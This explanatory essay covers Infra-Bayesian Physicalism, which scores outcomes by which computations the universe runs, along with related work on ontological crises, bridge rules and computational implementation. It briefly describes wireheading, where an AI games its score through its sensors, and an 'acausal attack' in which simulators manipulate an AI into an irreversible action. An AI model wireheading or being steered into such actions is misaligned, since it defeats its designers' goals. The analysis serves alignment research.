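# Should an agent's loss depend on which computations the universe runs?

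## Agents, losses and worst-case reasoning

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) presents a mathematical theory of how an agent could reason and act in a world that contains it. Outcomes are usually scored by what the agent observes or by the physical state of the world. In this theory, the agent scores them by which computations the universe runs and what those computations output. In the original version, running one more computation could never make an outcome's score worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) gives new definitions that remove this constraint.

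In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines someone who wants an AI that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. He picked diamond because the goal can be defined precisely without mentioning human values. The AI would maximize the time each carbon atom spends covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, added up over all carbon atoms. He still thought the problem extremely hard, even for a programmer with unlimited computing power.

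The programmer has to decide what the AI's score depends on. If it depends on images from the AI's cameras, a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens scores as well as real diamonds. This is a simple case of wireheading, which means getting a good score by acting on the sensors instead of on the thing the designer cared about. The score could instead depend on the physical state of the world. That is closer to what the programmer wanted, but the score then has to refer to carbon atoms, and the AI's best theory of physics may contain only quantum fields. The score could also depend on which computations are running. Kosoy and Appel write that for a diamond maximizer, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. Roughly, a program runs if the physical world would differ had the program's output been different, so on this view a lump of diamond can run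 the relevant physics without a computer.

### Policies, losses and the Cartesian agent

Whichever score the programmer picks, the agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation. A history is a finite record of these pairs, such as "heat the chamber, read 1,400 degrees, raise the pressure, see a crack". A policy is a function π: H → A from the set of histories H to the set of actions A. It gives the agent's next action after every possible history. Even with two actions, two observations and a horizon of three steps, there are 21 histories after which the agent might have to act, and so 2²¹ policies, about two million.

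A loss function L gives each outcome a number that the agent tries to make small. It is a utility function with the sign reversed, and nothing of substance hangs on which of the two an author uses. In the simplest setting the outcomes are complete histories, which Kosoy and Appel call destinies. A policy π and a probabilistic model μ of how the environment responds together fix a probability for every destiny d, and so an expected loss:

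E(π, μ) = Σ μ(d | π) · L(d), summed over all destinies d.

This setting assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its environment, crossed only by actions and observations. Such an agent is called a Cartesian agent, and the standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an ideal reinforcement learner. A reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward along with its observations and tries to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis. It gives each one a weight that shrinks with the length of the program that describes it, at about 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. As observations come in, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted them. It then plans ahead and takes the action with the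 highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that no computer can run this procedure exactly, and theorists use AIXI as a standard of comparison.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist and likens it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible interaction history. The agent then no longer needs an external reward signal, but the programmer still can't directly make it value diamonds, because a history is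 only a list of actions and observations. Two worlds that produce the same list get the same utility, however much diamond each contains.

### Why a single probability distribution may not be enough

A real AI is a machine inside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters to show why this matters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and she is smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out the ones that conflict with the evidence. This is a problem for Emmy because her list doesn't include a complete description of the world she lives in.

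Kosoy made the same point in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent itself does, and the agent "is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". This situation, in which the truth is not among the hypotheses, is called non-realizability.

A false assumption can do an agent very little harm or a lot, depending on the environment. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias and every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the agent gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's prediction settles near one half, which is wrong but tolerable. If instead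 the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the agent starts every run after the first favoring the wrong side, because each run is longer than all the earlier ones together. After seven flips it has seen five heads and gives the next one a probability of 6/9, but eight tails follow. After fifteen flips it gives tails a probability of 11/17, but sixteen heads follow.

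An agent's inability to model one part of the world can also stop it from learning the parts it can model. Suppose the world is a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern, while the odd-numbered ones come from a process too complicated for the agent to describe. A Bayesian agent has to assign some distribution to the odd bits, and that distribution will be wrong. Kosoy explained to Filan (2022, podcast episode 14) that the agent may then fail to learn the even bits as well, although its list of hypotheses includes the correct one about them. Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on the whole stream, so a hypothesis that predicts the even bits badly can still score higher by luck on the odd bits.

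### The worst-case rule

In infra-Bayesianism, the decision theory that Kosoy and Appel developed before they turned to physicalism, the agent does not have to assign probabilities to the odd bits. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits follow the pattern, whatever the odd bits are. Uncertainty for which the agent has no single probability is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

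A set of distributions gives a policy many expected losses instead of one. The infra-Bayesian rule takes the largest of them and chooses the policy that makes this largest value as small as possible. For a set M of distributions:

choose π to minimize max E(π, μ), with the maximum over all μ in M.

Kosoy's gloss is that the agent imagines an adversary who selects a distribution out of the set.

Suppose the diamond-making AI has to make a single choice between a fast press, which works very well on pure carbon and badly on impure carbon, and a slow growth process, which is mediocre on both. Its loss is the share of the carbon that fails to become diamond. The carbon comes from one of two mines, and the AI has no basis for assigning probabilities to them. The good mine sends pure carbon in 90% of its shipments, and the bad mine in 30%.

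| Policy | Loss, pure shipment | Loss, impure shipment | Expected loss, good mine | Expected loss, bad mine | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast press | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Slow growth | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst-case expected losses, 0.66 for the press and 0.47 for slow growth, and chooses slow growth. A Bayesian agent must first assign probabilities to the mines. At even odds it expects a loss of 0.42 from the press and 0.44 from slow growth, so it picks the press, as it would for any probability of the good mine above about 45%. The infra-Bayesian agent still averages over ordinary chance within each mine, whereas an agent that considered only the worst possible shipment would compare 0.9 with 0.5. Adding every purity rate between 30% and 90% to the set would not change the infra-Bayesian agent's choice,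 because expected loss is linear in the purity rate and the worst case is therefore always at one of the two ends.

The agent's pessimism gives it a guarantee that slow growth loses at most 0.47 in expectation if the true distribution lies anywhere in the set. Kosoy told Filan that averaging over the set would remove this guarantee, because any average is itself a single distribution, and the agent's guarantees would then hold only when that distribution fits the world.

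Gelb gives a betting example in which averaging goes wrong more sharply. Two yes-or-no questions each have an even chance of a yes. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which one to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob wins $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to bet. He assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so the bet looks favourable and he takes it. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time Omega can choose one that he gets wrong. His expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every distribution over the answers and Omega's choice that fits the even odds. Any bet she could make has an expected loss under some distribution in that set, while refusing costs nothing under any of them, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss, but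 he would have to drop his assumption about cause and effect and believe that his answer somehow bears on the truth.

Recent experiments measure how much an agent can lose by being cautious. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for very small problems. In one test, an agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, which give a reward with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better lever also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000; in a safe world, it doesn't. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether its world was safe or risky as a matter of Knightian uncertainty. When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent began 99% sure that its world was safe, the Bayesian's median shortfall against the best possible policy was about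 610, and the infra-Bayesian's was under 10. A Bayesian with the correct prior, choosing greedily, did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian fell short by 39.6 and a well-informed Bayesian by 0.4. So the infra-Bayesian rule is useful when the agent's probabilities would have been badly wrong, and its performance depends heavily on which distributions are included in the set it considers.

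Infra-Bayesian agents still use ordinary probabilities at one level. They can have a prior over hypotheses, as AIXI does, but each hypothesis is itself a set.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the members of these sets are contributions, which are slightly more general than probability distributions. A contribution θ on a finite set X gives each element of X a number of at least 0, and the numbers sum to at most 1. For example, setting some of the probabilities in a distribution to 0 and leaving the rest unchanged gives a contribution. An ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed (it contains its limit points), convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and downward closed (if it contains θ, it contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ).

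Kosoy and Appel write Θ(f) for the maximum of Σ θ(x) · f(x) over all θ in Θ, so when f is a loss, Θ(f) is the worst expected loss over the set. The members that downward closure adds can't raise this maximum as long as the loss is never negative. For the two mines, X has the elements "pure" and "impure", and Θ is the smallest ultracontribution that contains (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). Θ(f) is then 0.66 for the press and 0.47 for slow growth, as in the table.

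## The case for valuing computations

An agent that reasons by worst cases needs a loss for every outcome, whatever the outcomes are. Kosoy and Appel chose facts about programs as the outcomes. Their case for this choice comes down to four premises:

1. An agent should be able to care about things it doesn't observe.
2. A loss over physical states stops making sense when the agent's theory of physics changes.
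3. Translating every theory of physics into one fixed vocabulary of value makes hypotheses more complex and easier to manipulate.
4. Programs need no such translation, because every hypothesis and every agent can refer to the same programs.

The choice also implies that a simulated diamond is worth as much as a real one, which Kosoy accepts and some philosophers reject.

### Caring about what nobody observes

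Kosoy supports the first premise with two examples in her interview with Filan. She cares about a person's suffering even when she can't see the person, and an AI built to make paperclips would want more of them whether or not it was looking at them. The philosopher Robert Elliot gives a sharper example in *Faking Nature* (1982), where he imagines that somebody secretly swaps his Vermeer for a perfect replica. He never finds out and enjoys the painting as much as before, yet he has lost something he valued. A loss function that depends only on observations has the same value before and after the swap.

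Engineers have a practical reason to agree. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that people build agents to change the world, so a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes they want, and the agent may find ways to manipulate it.

Giving up the premise would have one advantage. An agent like AIXI, which only maximizes its reward signal, never has to reinterpret its goal, because the set of possible observation sequences stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. A designer who wants only a certain reading on a dial can therefore give up the premise.

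The first premise isn't yet a reason to value programs rather than physical states. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes agents whose utility depends on a model of the environment that they learn from their own actions and observations. Such an agent can also care about things it isn't observing.

### The ontological crisis

An agent's ontology is the vocabulary of states in which it describes the world. De Blanc considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its description of the world at all. Its old utility function no longer applies to anything in that description. The agent has to resolve this ontological crisis before it can plan.

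Kosoy and Appel's agent would face the problem from the start, because it considers many hypotheses at once and each has its own set of physical states. A loss defined on the states of one hypothesis is undefined on the states of another.

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function U from an old model O₀ to a new model O₁. The method builds a map φ from the new states to the old ones and gives each new state the utility of its old counterpart. The map can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to two old states with probability one half each, its utility is the average of theirs.

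To find φ, he assumes that both models have finitely many hidden states and share the same actions and observations. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. A good translation should let either model stand in for the other. He therefore also looks for a map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Suppose the agent wants to know what action x does in the new model. It could translate its state into the old model, apply the old model's transition and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold the other way round:

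φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x.

The two models should also lead the agent to expect the same observations:

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best result from ten runs of the search was this map:

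| Location in the new model | Counterpart in the old model |
|---|---|
| Left end | Left end |
| Second | Second |
| Third (the middle) | Second (probability 0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Right end | Right end |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. The translation also loses little information. If the agent translates one of the old corridor's two inner locations into the new model and back, it gets the same location back with a probability of about 0.85.

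The method also assigns utilities that no programmer chose. Suppose the goal had been to stand at the third of the four locations. After the translation, the fourth location has a utility of 1, and the agent would now consider the middle of the corridor about half as good. That value is a by-product of a search for matching matrices, though it may be reasonable.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It doesn't cover new sensors, time steps of different lengths or continuous models. The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so matching the observations is enough to settle where the goal goes. Matching observations wouldn't be enough for an agent that cares about things it can't observe.

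In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the programmer instead specifies the objects that matter, and the agent searches its learned model for structures that match the specifications. If it finds none, it either fails or keeps searching. A loss over physical states needs a new translation for every new theory, and neither proposal gives a reliable way to produce one for real physics, though neither shows that such a loss is hopeless.

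### Bridge rules

Kosoy and Appel consider a simple remedy in which the programmer fixes one vocabulary of value, Φ₀, where words like "paperclip" and "red" have meaning. Every hypothesis must include a map ν from its physical states to Φ₀, and the loss is a function on Φ₀ alone.

They reject this because ν is a bridge rule, and bridge rules already cause trouble for Cartesian agents. A bridge rule connects the basic quantities of a physical theory to something outside the theory, such as the pixels of a camera. Quantum field theory is compact, but it doesn't directly predict what someone will see when they turn their head two degrees to the right. A Cartesian agent can only use hypotheses about its own observations, so it has to add that translation to the laws of physics. Kosoy told Filan that the translation is "something monstrous". The combined hypothesis is therefore very complicated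 even when it contains the true laws of physics, which counts against it for an agent that favors simple hypotheses.

Bridge rules also shorten the descriptions of some absurd hypotheses. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent might take seriously the idea that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, when the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. A physicist would find this crazy, because a towel on one camera is a complicated event with no special role in nature. But the agent's hypothesis already contains a translation into pixels, so specifying "all pixels are black" takes only a few more bits.

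A map to a vocabulary of value has the same effect. Kosoy and Appel's example is the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. Suppose that with ν, this clause takes 20 bits to state. Under a prior like AIXI's, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Without ν, the clause would have to describe red paperclips in terms of quantum fields. If that took 10,000 bits, the hypothesis would get 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times less weight than ordinary physics, and the agent could safely ignore it.

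Penalizing long bridge rules also gives outsiders a way to manipulate the agent. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine intelligent beings in a universe with simple physics who want to influence ours. They simulate our AI and write its observations into something easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. As far as the AI can tell, it could be on Earth, with a long bridge rule from physics to its camera, or in the simulation, with a short one. If the short rule is a hundred bits shorter, the AI considers the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, other things being equal. The simulators can then feed it correct predictions until one false prediction would make it do something irreversible, and feed it that one. Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack, because the attackers never touch our universe. They think it would work on ν too, because the attackers would encode a description of the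 world in the vocabulary of value into microscopic details of their own universe, which makes ν short.

They raise the objection themselves that a bridge rule may not be so hard to learn. If the rule takes a thousand bits to specify, an ideal learner with AIXI's prior should find it after roughly a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions. They reply that practical learners can make far more errors than that. An agent that has to guess a password of n binary digits needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, so ten more digits make the task about a thousand times longer. An attacker also needs the agent to make only one mistake, provided it is the right one.

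A better reason to distrust ν is that no observation can favor the correct map to paperclips. An agent with the wrong rule for its camera makes wrong predictions about pixels, so evidence eventually corrects the rule. But two hypotheses with the same physics and camera rule lead to exactly the same predictions even if their maps to paperclips differ, so the choice between them always depends on the agent's initial preference for simplicity.

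This objection applies to maps that come as part of a hypothesis. De Blanc instead had in mind a single procedure that computes every translation from the structure of the models before anyone turns the agent on, so a hypothesis couldn't come with whatever map made it simplest. If his procedure worked for real physics, the third premise would be much weaker.

### A vocabulary that every hypothesis shares

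A program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63 whether the world consists of classical particles, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of. If the loss depends only on which programs run and what they output, the same loss function applies to every hypothesis about physics. It therefore stays the same when the agent changes its theory of physics, though the agent may change its mind about which programs are running.

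The programmer still has to translate what she values into a program. If she wants diamonds, she must pick a theory that defines "diamond" and then specify the program that simulates that theory. Kosoy and Appel suggest classical physics or nonrelativistic quantum mechanics. The two definitions might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice. But the programmer chooses only once, and in a theory she understands. After that, the agent only has to determine whether the world, as its best hypothesis describes it, runs the program. The fourth premise therefore depends on a general test of whether a physical world runs a given program, and that test must not rely on bridge rules in another form.

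Defining losses over programs also makes it possible to compare what two agents want. Suppose a household robot receives joint angles and camera images, while its owner has eyes and ears. If each has a Cartesian loss, each loss is a function of that agent's own histories. No history belongs to both, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the two losses to be the same. Ogren argues that this makes it hard even to define alignment between two agents. Losses over programs all take the same inputs, so two of them are the same if they give the same number for every input. Kosoy and Appel expect that this would also make it easier to transfer a user's loss to an AI with different sensors.

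The comparison is more complicated for selfish agents, because a selfish loss refers to the agent's own source code. Two agents that each want only their own happiness may follow the same formula and still care about different programs. Agents with the same loss can also disagree about which programs are running. Kosoy told Filan that she had conjectured, but not proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree.

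### Is a simulated diamond worth as much as a real one?

Filan asked Kosoy whether a physicalist agent could want one thing if the world is classical and another if it is quantum. For example, someone might care about chairs only because he thinks they are arrangements of classical particles, and prefer sofas once he learns that the world is quantum. Kosoy said that in some sense the agent can't have such preferences. Filan then compared a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical universe with a classical world that contains a computer simulating a quantum universe. He suggested that the agent's loss must be the same in both, because both worlds run the classical program and the quantum program, and Kosoy said that was "about right."

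She defends the result that a physicalist agent values a thing and a simulation of it equally. She doesn't see why her liking for trees and happy people should depend on whether the world is ultimately made of strings or quarks, or on whether we already live in a simulation. Her view also removes the need to explain what separates a simulated thing from a real one, though she grants that some people will find the view objectionable.

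The philosopher David Chalmers's work gives some support to valuing computations. *The Virtual and the Real* (2018) argues that life in a virtual world can be valuable in much the same way as ordinary life. His *Précis of Reality+* argues that life in a virtual world as complex as ours is roughly as valuable as life on another planet that people have made habitable, which is roughly as valuable as ordinary life. Chalmers also holds that the truth of our everyday beliefs depends mainly on the causal structure of the world, and that a simulation has roughly the same causal structure as its original. On this view, photons are whatever plays the role of photons, so if we live in a simulation, photons are digital objects and still exist.

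Chalmers's argument is not enough to support Kosoy's position. Chalmers is writing about the lives of conscious beings, and he thinks that only they matter morally in their own right. Someone who wants a diamond could accept his whole argument and still feel cheated by a simulated one.

Elliot explains why a person might feel cheated. He considers a mining company that wants to dig up sand dunes and promises to restore them perfectly. The company might argue that if the new dunes are exactly like the old ones, they must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that only a thing's present properties can matter, and not its origin. He describes a beautiful carved object that he treasures until he learns that someone was killed so that the carver could use the bone. The object hasn't changed, but he no longer values it in the same way. He also describes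 John, who loves wilderness. A machine that gives John the experience of hiking would short-change him. A forest of plastic trees would short-change him somewhat less, and a real forest replanted on an old strip mine much less, though even that is not quite what he wants. A planet that people have made habitable resembles the replanted forest on a much larger scale, so someone who agrees with Elliot has a reason to resist the second step of the argument in *Précis of Reality+*.

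Kosoy's agent could accept much of Elliot's view about origins. The programs in its loss can simulate whole histories, and a history in which Vermeer painted the picture differs from one in which a forger did, so its loss can rank the original above the replica. But the agent can't prefer a history that happens in basic physics to the same history on a computer. If origins matter in the way Elliot thinks, whether a history is simulated should matter too, since somebody designed the simulation.

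According to *Historical Environmental Values* (2013), many philosophers have followed Elliot, partly because other accounts of nature's value can't deal with the question of substitution. Champagne (2024), replying to Chalmers, quotes a teenager's "Who cares if it's real?" and answers that many people do, himself included. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects instead that virtual reality and games only ever implement selected features of their originals. Kosoy could agree, because a video game with a picture of a diamond doesn't run the physics that defines diamonds, so her agent would give it no credit.

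The four premises are reasons to look for a vocabulary that all hypotheses share, but they don't imply that simulations and originals have equal value. That follows from choosing programs as the vocabulary. A person who wants real diamonds can accept every premise and still reject that choice, especially since it might lead the agent to simulate diamonds instead of making them.

### An earlier theory with preferences over programs

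Kosoy and Appel were not the first to define an agent's preferences over programs. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, sketched what people later called updateless decision theory. The agent is a program S that receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. It has a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that it cares about, some of which call S as a subroutine. Its utility function U takes a list of execution histories ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, one for each program, where an execution history is a record of everything that happens as the program runs. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how likely each list of histories would be if S returned Y on this input. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility:

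choose Y to maximize Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩).

In one of Dai's examples, an agent has $100 and Omega, the predictor from the betting example, flips a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai writes this as a short program that calls S, and the agent cares about its average final balance. If S outputs "pay" on heads and Omega predicts perfectly, the balance is $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. If S outputs "refuse", the balance is $100 either way. So the agent pays when it sees heads, even though it then gets nothing in return.

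To cover preferences about the physical world, Dai treats the universe as one more program that contains S. If the agent doesn't know which program the universe is, its designer has to specify preferences over all the candidate programs. Dai lists translating human preferences faithfully into this form as a major open problem. McAllister (2011) later restated the theory more formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, again with a sequence of programs and a set of possible execution histories for each.

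Dai's theory has no test for which programs a physical world runs. Every program on the agent's list has a mathematical execution history, whether or not any matter runs it. The agent can have preferences about how a program turns out, but not about whether it runs. Dai even suggests, as a default assumption, that every mathematical structure exists physically, in which case there is nothing to test. Kosoy and Appel's agent, however, wants some programs to run that otherwise might not, so it needs a way to tell from a description of atoms or fields whether a lump of carbon is running the program that defines diamond.

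## What it means for the universe to run a computation

Under the simple mapping account, a physical system runs a program if each of its states stands for a program state and it passes through them in the order the program prescribes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces this account to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and shows that it counts even a warming rock as running a program. In its example, a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock produces 0101. Under this account, it has therefore run the program of a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) that takes its own output as input.

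In 1988 Putnam turned this trick into a general argument, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out step by step. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Putnam divides the seven minutes into seven stages. To show that the rock runs a program that alternates between states A and B, he defines A as "in stage 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "in stage 2, 4 or 6". The same method works for any other sequence of states. John Searle reached a similar conclusion by arguing that what an object computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

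If Putnam is right, every program always runs, so the part of a physicalist agent's loss that depends on which programs run never changes. The agent then has no reason to make diamonds instead of leaving the carbon alone. Schweizer accepts Putnam's simple account and argues that the kind of computational theory of mind it threatens was not worth keeping. A philosopher of mind can respond this way, but Kosoy and Appel can't, because they need the agent's loss to vary with which programs run.

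### Chalmers's answer

Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to pass through the sequence of states that Putnam maps to the program. If an object runs a program that goes from state A to state B, then whenever the object is in a state that stands for A, it would move to one that stands for B, however it got there. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because a passing cloud could have sent it into a different state. Putnam's mapping also covers only one run. Most programs have states that a particular run never reaches, and the mapping gives these no physical counterpart, even though the program determines what would happen in them.

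Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it (a scratch will do). Let [i, j] mean clock state i with dial setting j. Let [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on stand for the successive states of the program. If the program has a state P that this run never reaches, let [1, 2] stand for P, [2, 2] for the state after P, and so on, with a new dial setting for each state not yet covered. The rock now meets the requirement, because it would go from any state of the program to the correct next one, including states this run never reaches. By his requirement, then, any object with a clock and a dial runs every program that takes no input.

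The conditions for running a program are stricter when the program takes inputs, but still not strict enough. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it meets all the conditions for running the second machine's program. He concludes that the states need internal structure, which makes the conditions much harder for a rock to meet. Each state should be a list of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program prescribes.

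In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies that over a finite period every open system goes through the trace of a program's run, which is a more modest claim than Putnam's. Chalmers had conceded something close to this, so they still disagree about whether a trace is enough to count as running the program. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin that supports Bishop's side. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that happens to be idle. This changes what the system would have done in other circumstances but nothing that actually happens, so it is hard to believe that it could alter the system's conscious experience. This is a serious argument about consciousness, but it matters less for writing a diamond maximizer's loss function. That requires a definition that separates diamonds from soot, and traces are too easy to find in both.

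### Changing the answer instead of the machine

Kosoy and Appel also rely on counterfactuals, but they ask what the physical world would be like if the program's output were different, whereas Chalmers asks what the object would do if its state or input were different. Suppose a calculator works out 7 × 9 and displays 63. If the product were 42, the display would show 42, but a rock next to the calculator would warm up exactly as it does now. So the calculator runs the multiplication and the rock doesn't, and we can conclude this without matching states of the rock with states of a program.

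An agent that hasn't worked out 7 × 9 can consider each answer in turn, including impossible ones such as 42, because for all it knows any of them may be right. Kosoy told Filan that to suppose a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the distributions in its set that give every other output a probability of zero.

This notion of running is still broad. By Ogren's account, someone who multiplies 7 by 9 in their head also runs the computation, and so does a grid of 63 objects in seven rows of nine. A rock runs the programs that calculate its own physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the view that everything computes everything from the milder view that everything computes something, and Kosoy and Appel's theory is of the milder kind. Some philosophers object even to the milder view, because it puts rocks in the same class as laptops. One alternative, the mechanistic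 account, says that a system computes only if its parts are organized to perform a function. This account wouldn't help a diamond maximizer, because a natural diamond has no function.

### Computational universes and manifest facts

Kosoy and Appel's formal test starts with a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A computational universe γ is a function from R to Σ, so it assigns an output to every program. Γ is the set of all such functions. If R contains ten programs that each output yes or no, Γ has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 elements, and only one of them assigns every program its correct output. γ also assigns outputs to programs that never finish. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because the agent will never see evidence for or against such an output.

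Φ is a set of physical states, each of which describes the entire physical world across all of time. Every hypothesis can have its own Φ. The hypothesis is a joint belief Θ over Γ × Φ, the set of pairs (γ, φ) where γ is a computational universe and φ is a physical state. More precisely, Θ is an ultracontribution on these pairs that includes at least one full probability distribution. In the calculator example, Θ allows the pairs "the product is 63, the display shows 63" and "the product is 42, the display shows 42", but no pair in which the two numbers differ.

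The manifest facts α are the set of computational universes in Γ that are compatible with the physical world. If two programs, p and q, each output 0 or 1, then 01 denotes the universe in which p outputs 0 and q outputs 1.

| α | What the physical world settles |
|---|---|
| {00} | Both programs run, and both output 0 |
| {00, 01} | p runs and outputs 0; q doesn't run |
| {00, 11} | The two outputs are equal, but not what they are |
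| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing about either program |

The third row shows why Kosoy and Appel use sets of universes rather than just a list of the programs that run. A lamp that lights up only when p and q agree would produce this row. Neither program runs by itself, but the world contains a fact about the pair. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement. The world can also contain partial information about a single program. If a program outputs a digit and the only trace of it in the world is a light that shows whether the digit is even, then α rules out only five of the ten digits.

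### The bridge transform

A hypothesis Θ covers programs and physics but doesn't mention α. The bridge transform fills this in. It takes Θ and produces Br(Θ), an ultracontribution on triples (γ, α, φ). A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which γ is an element of α.
2. For every function s: Γ → Γ, pr(χ · s∗θ) is a member of Θ.

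The first condition requires that the physical world allow the true outputs. The second uses a three-step procedure. First, s∗ replaces γ with s(γ) in every triple and leaves α and φ unchanged. Then χ deletes the weight of any triple in which the new universe s(γ) is not in α. Finally, pr drops α, which leaves a contribution on pairs (γ, φ) that can be compared with Θ.

In the second condition, α is the set of computational universes that make no difference to physics. Swapping one universe in α for another while keeping the physical state fixed should therefore give a combination that the hypothesis allows. If s(γ) is outside α, the swap would have changed the physical world, so the condition imposes no requirement and the weight becomes zero.

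In the calculator example, suppose the product can only be 63 or 42, and someone claims that the calculator shows 63 without running the multiplication. This claim puts all the weight on the triple (63, {63, 42}, "display shows 63"). Let s send both candidates to 42. Since 42 is in α, nothing is deleted, and the result pairs a product of 42 with a display of 63. Θ excludes that pair, so the claim fails. If α is {63} instead, 42 is outside α, so the procedure deletes all the weight and leaves the contribution that is zero everywhere. Every ultracontribution contains this zero contribution, so the triple passes.

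Kosoy and Appel prove as a sanity check (Proposition 2.1) that Br(Θ) always exists and that dropping α from it gives back Θ. The transform therefore adds beliefs about which programs run without changing what the agent believes about outputs or physics.

They also admit that the definition didn't come from this intuition and is justified mostly by its mathematical properties. A later application of the theory, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, expresses some doubt about the second condition. Each element of Γ assigns outputs to many separate programs, but s can be any function, including one that scrambles these assignments without regard to which program is which. The article calls this somewhat unnatural. Its results mostly require only that, for any two universes, some s takes the first to the second, so they might still hold under a better definition.

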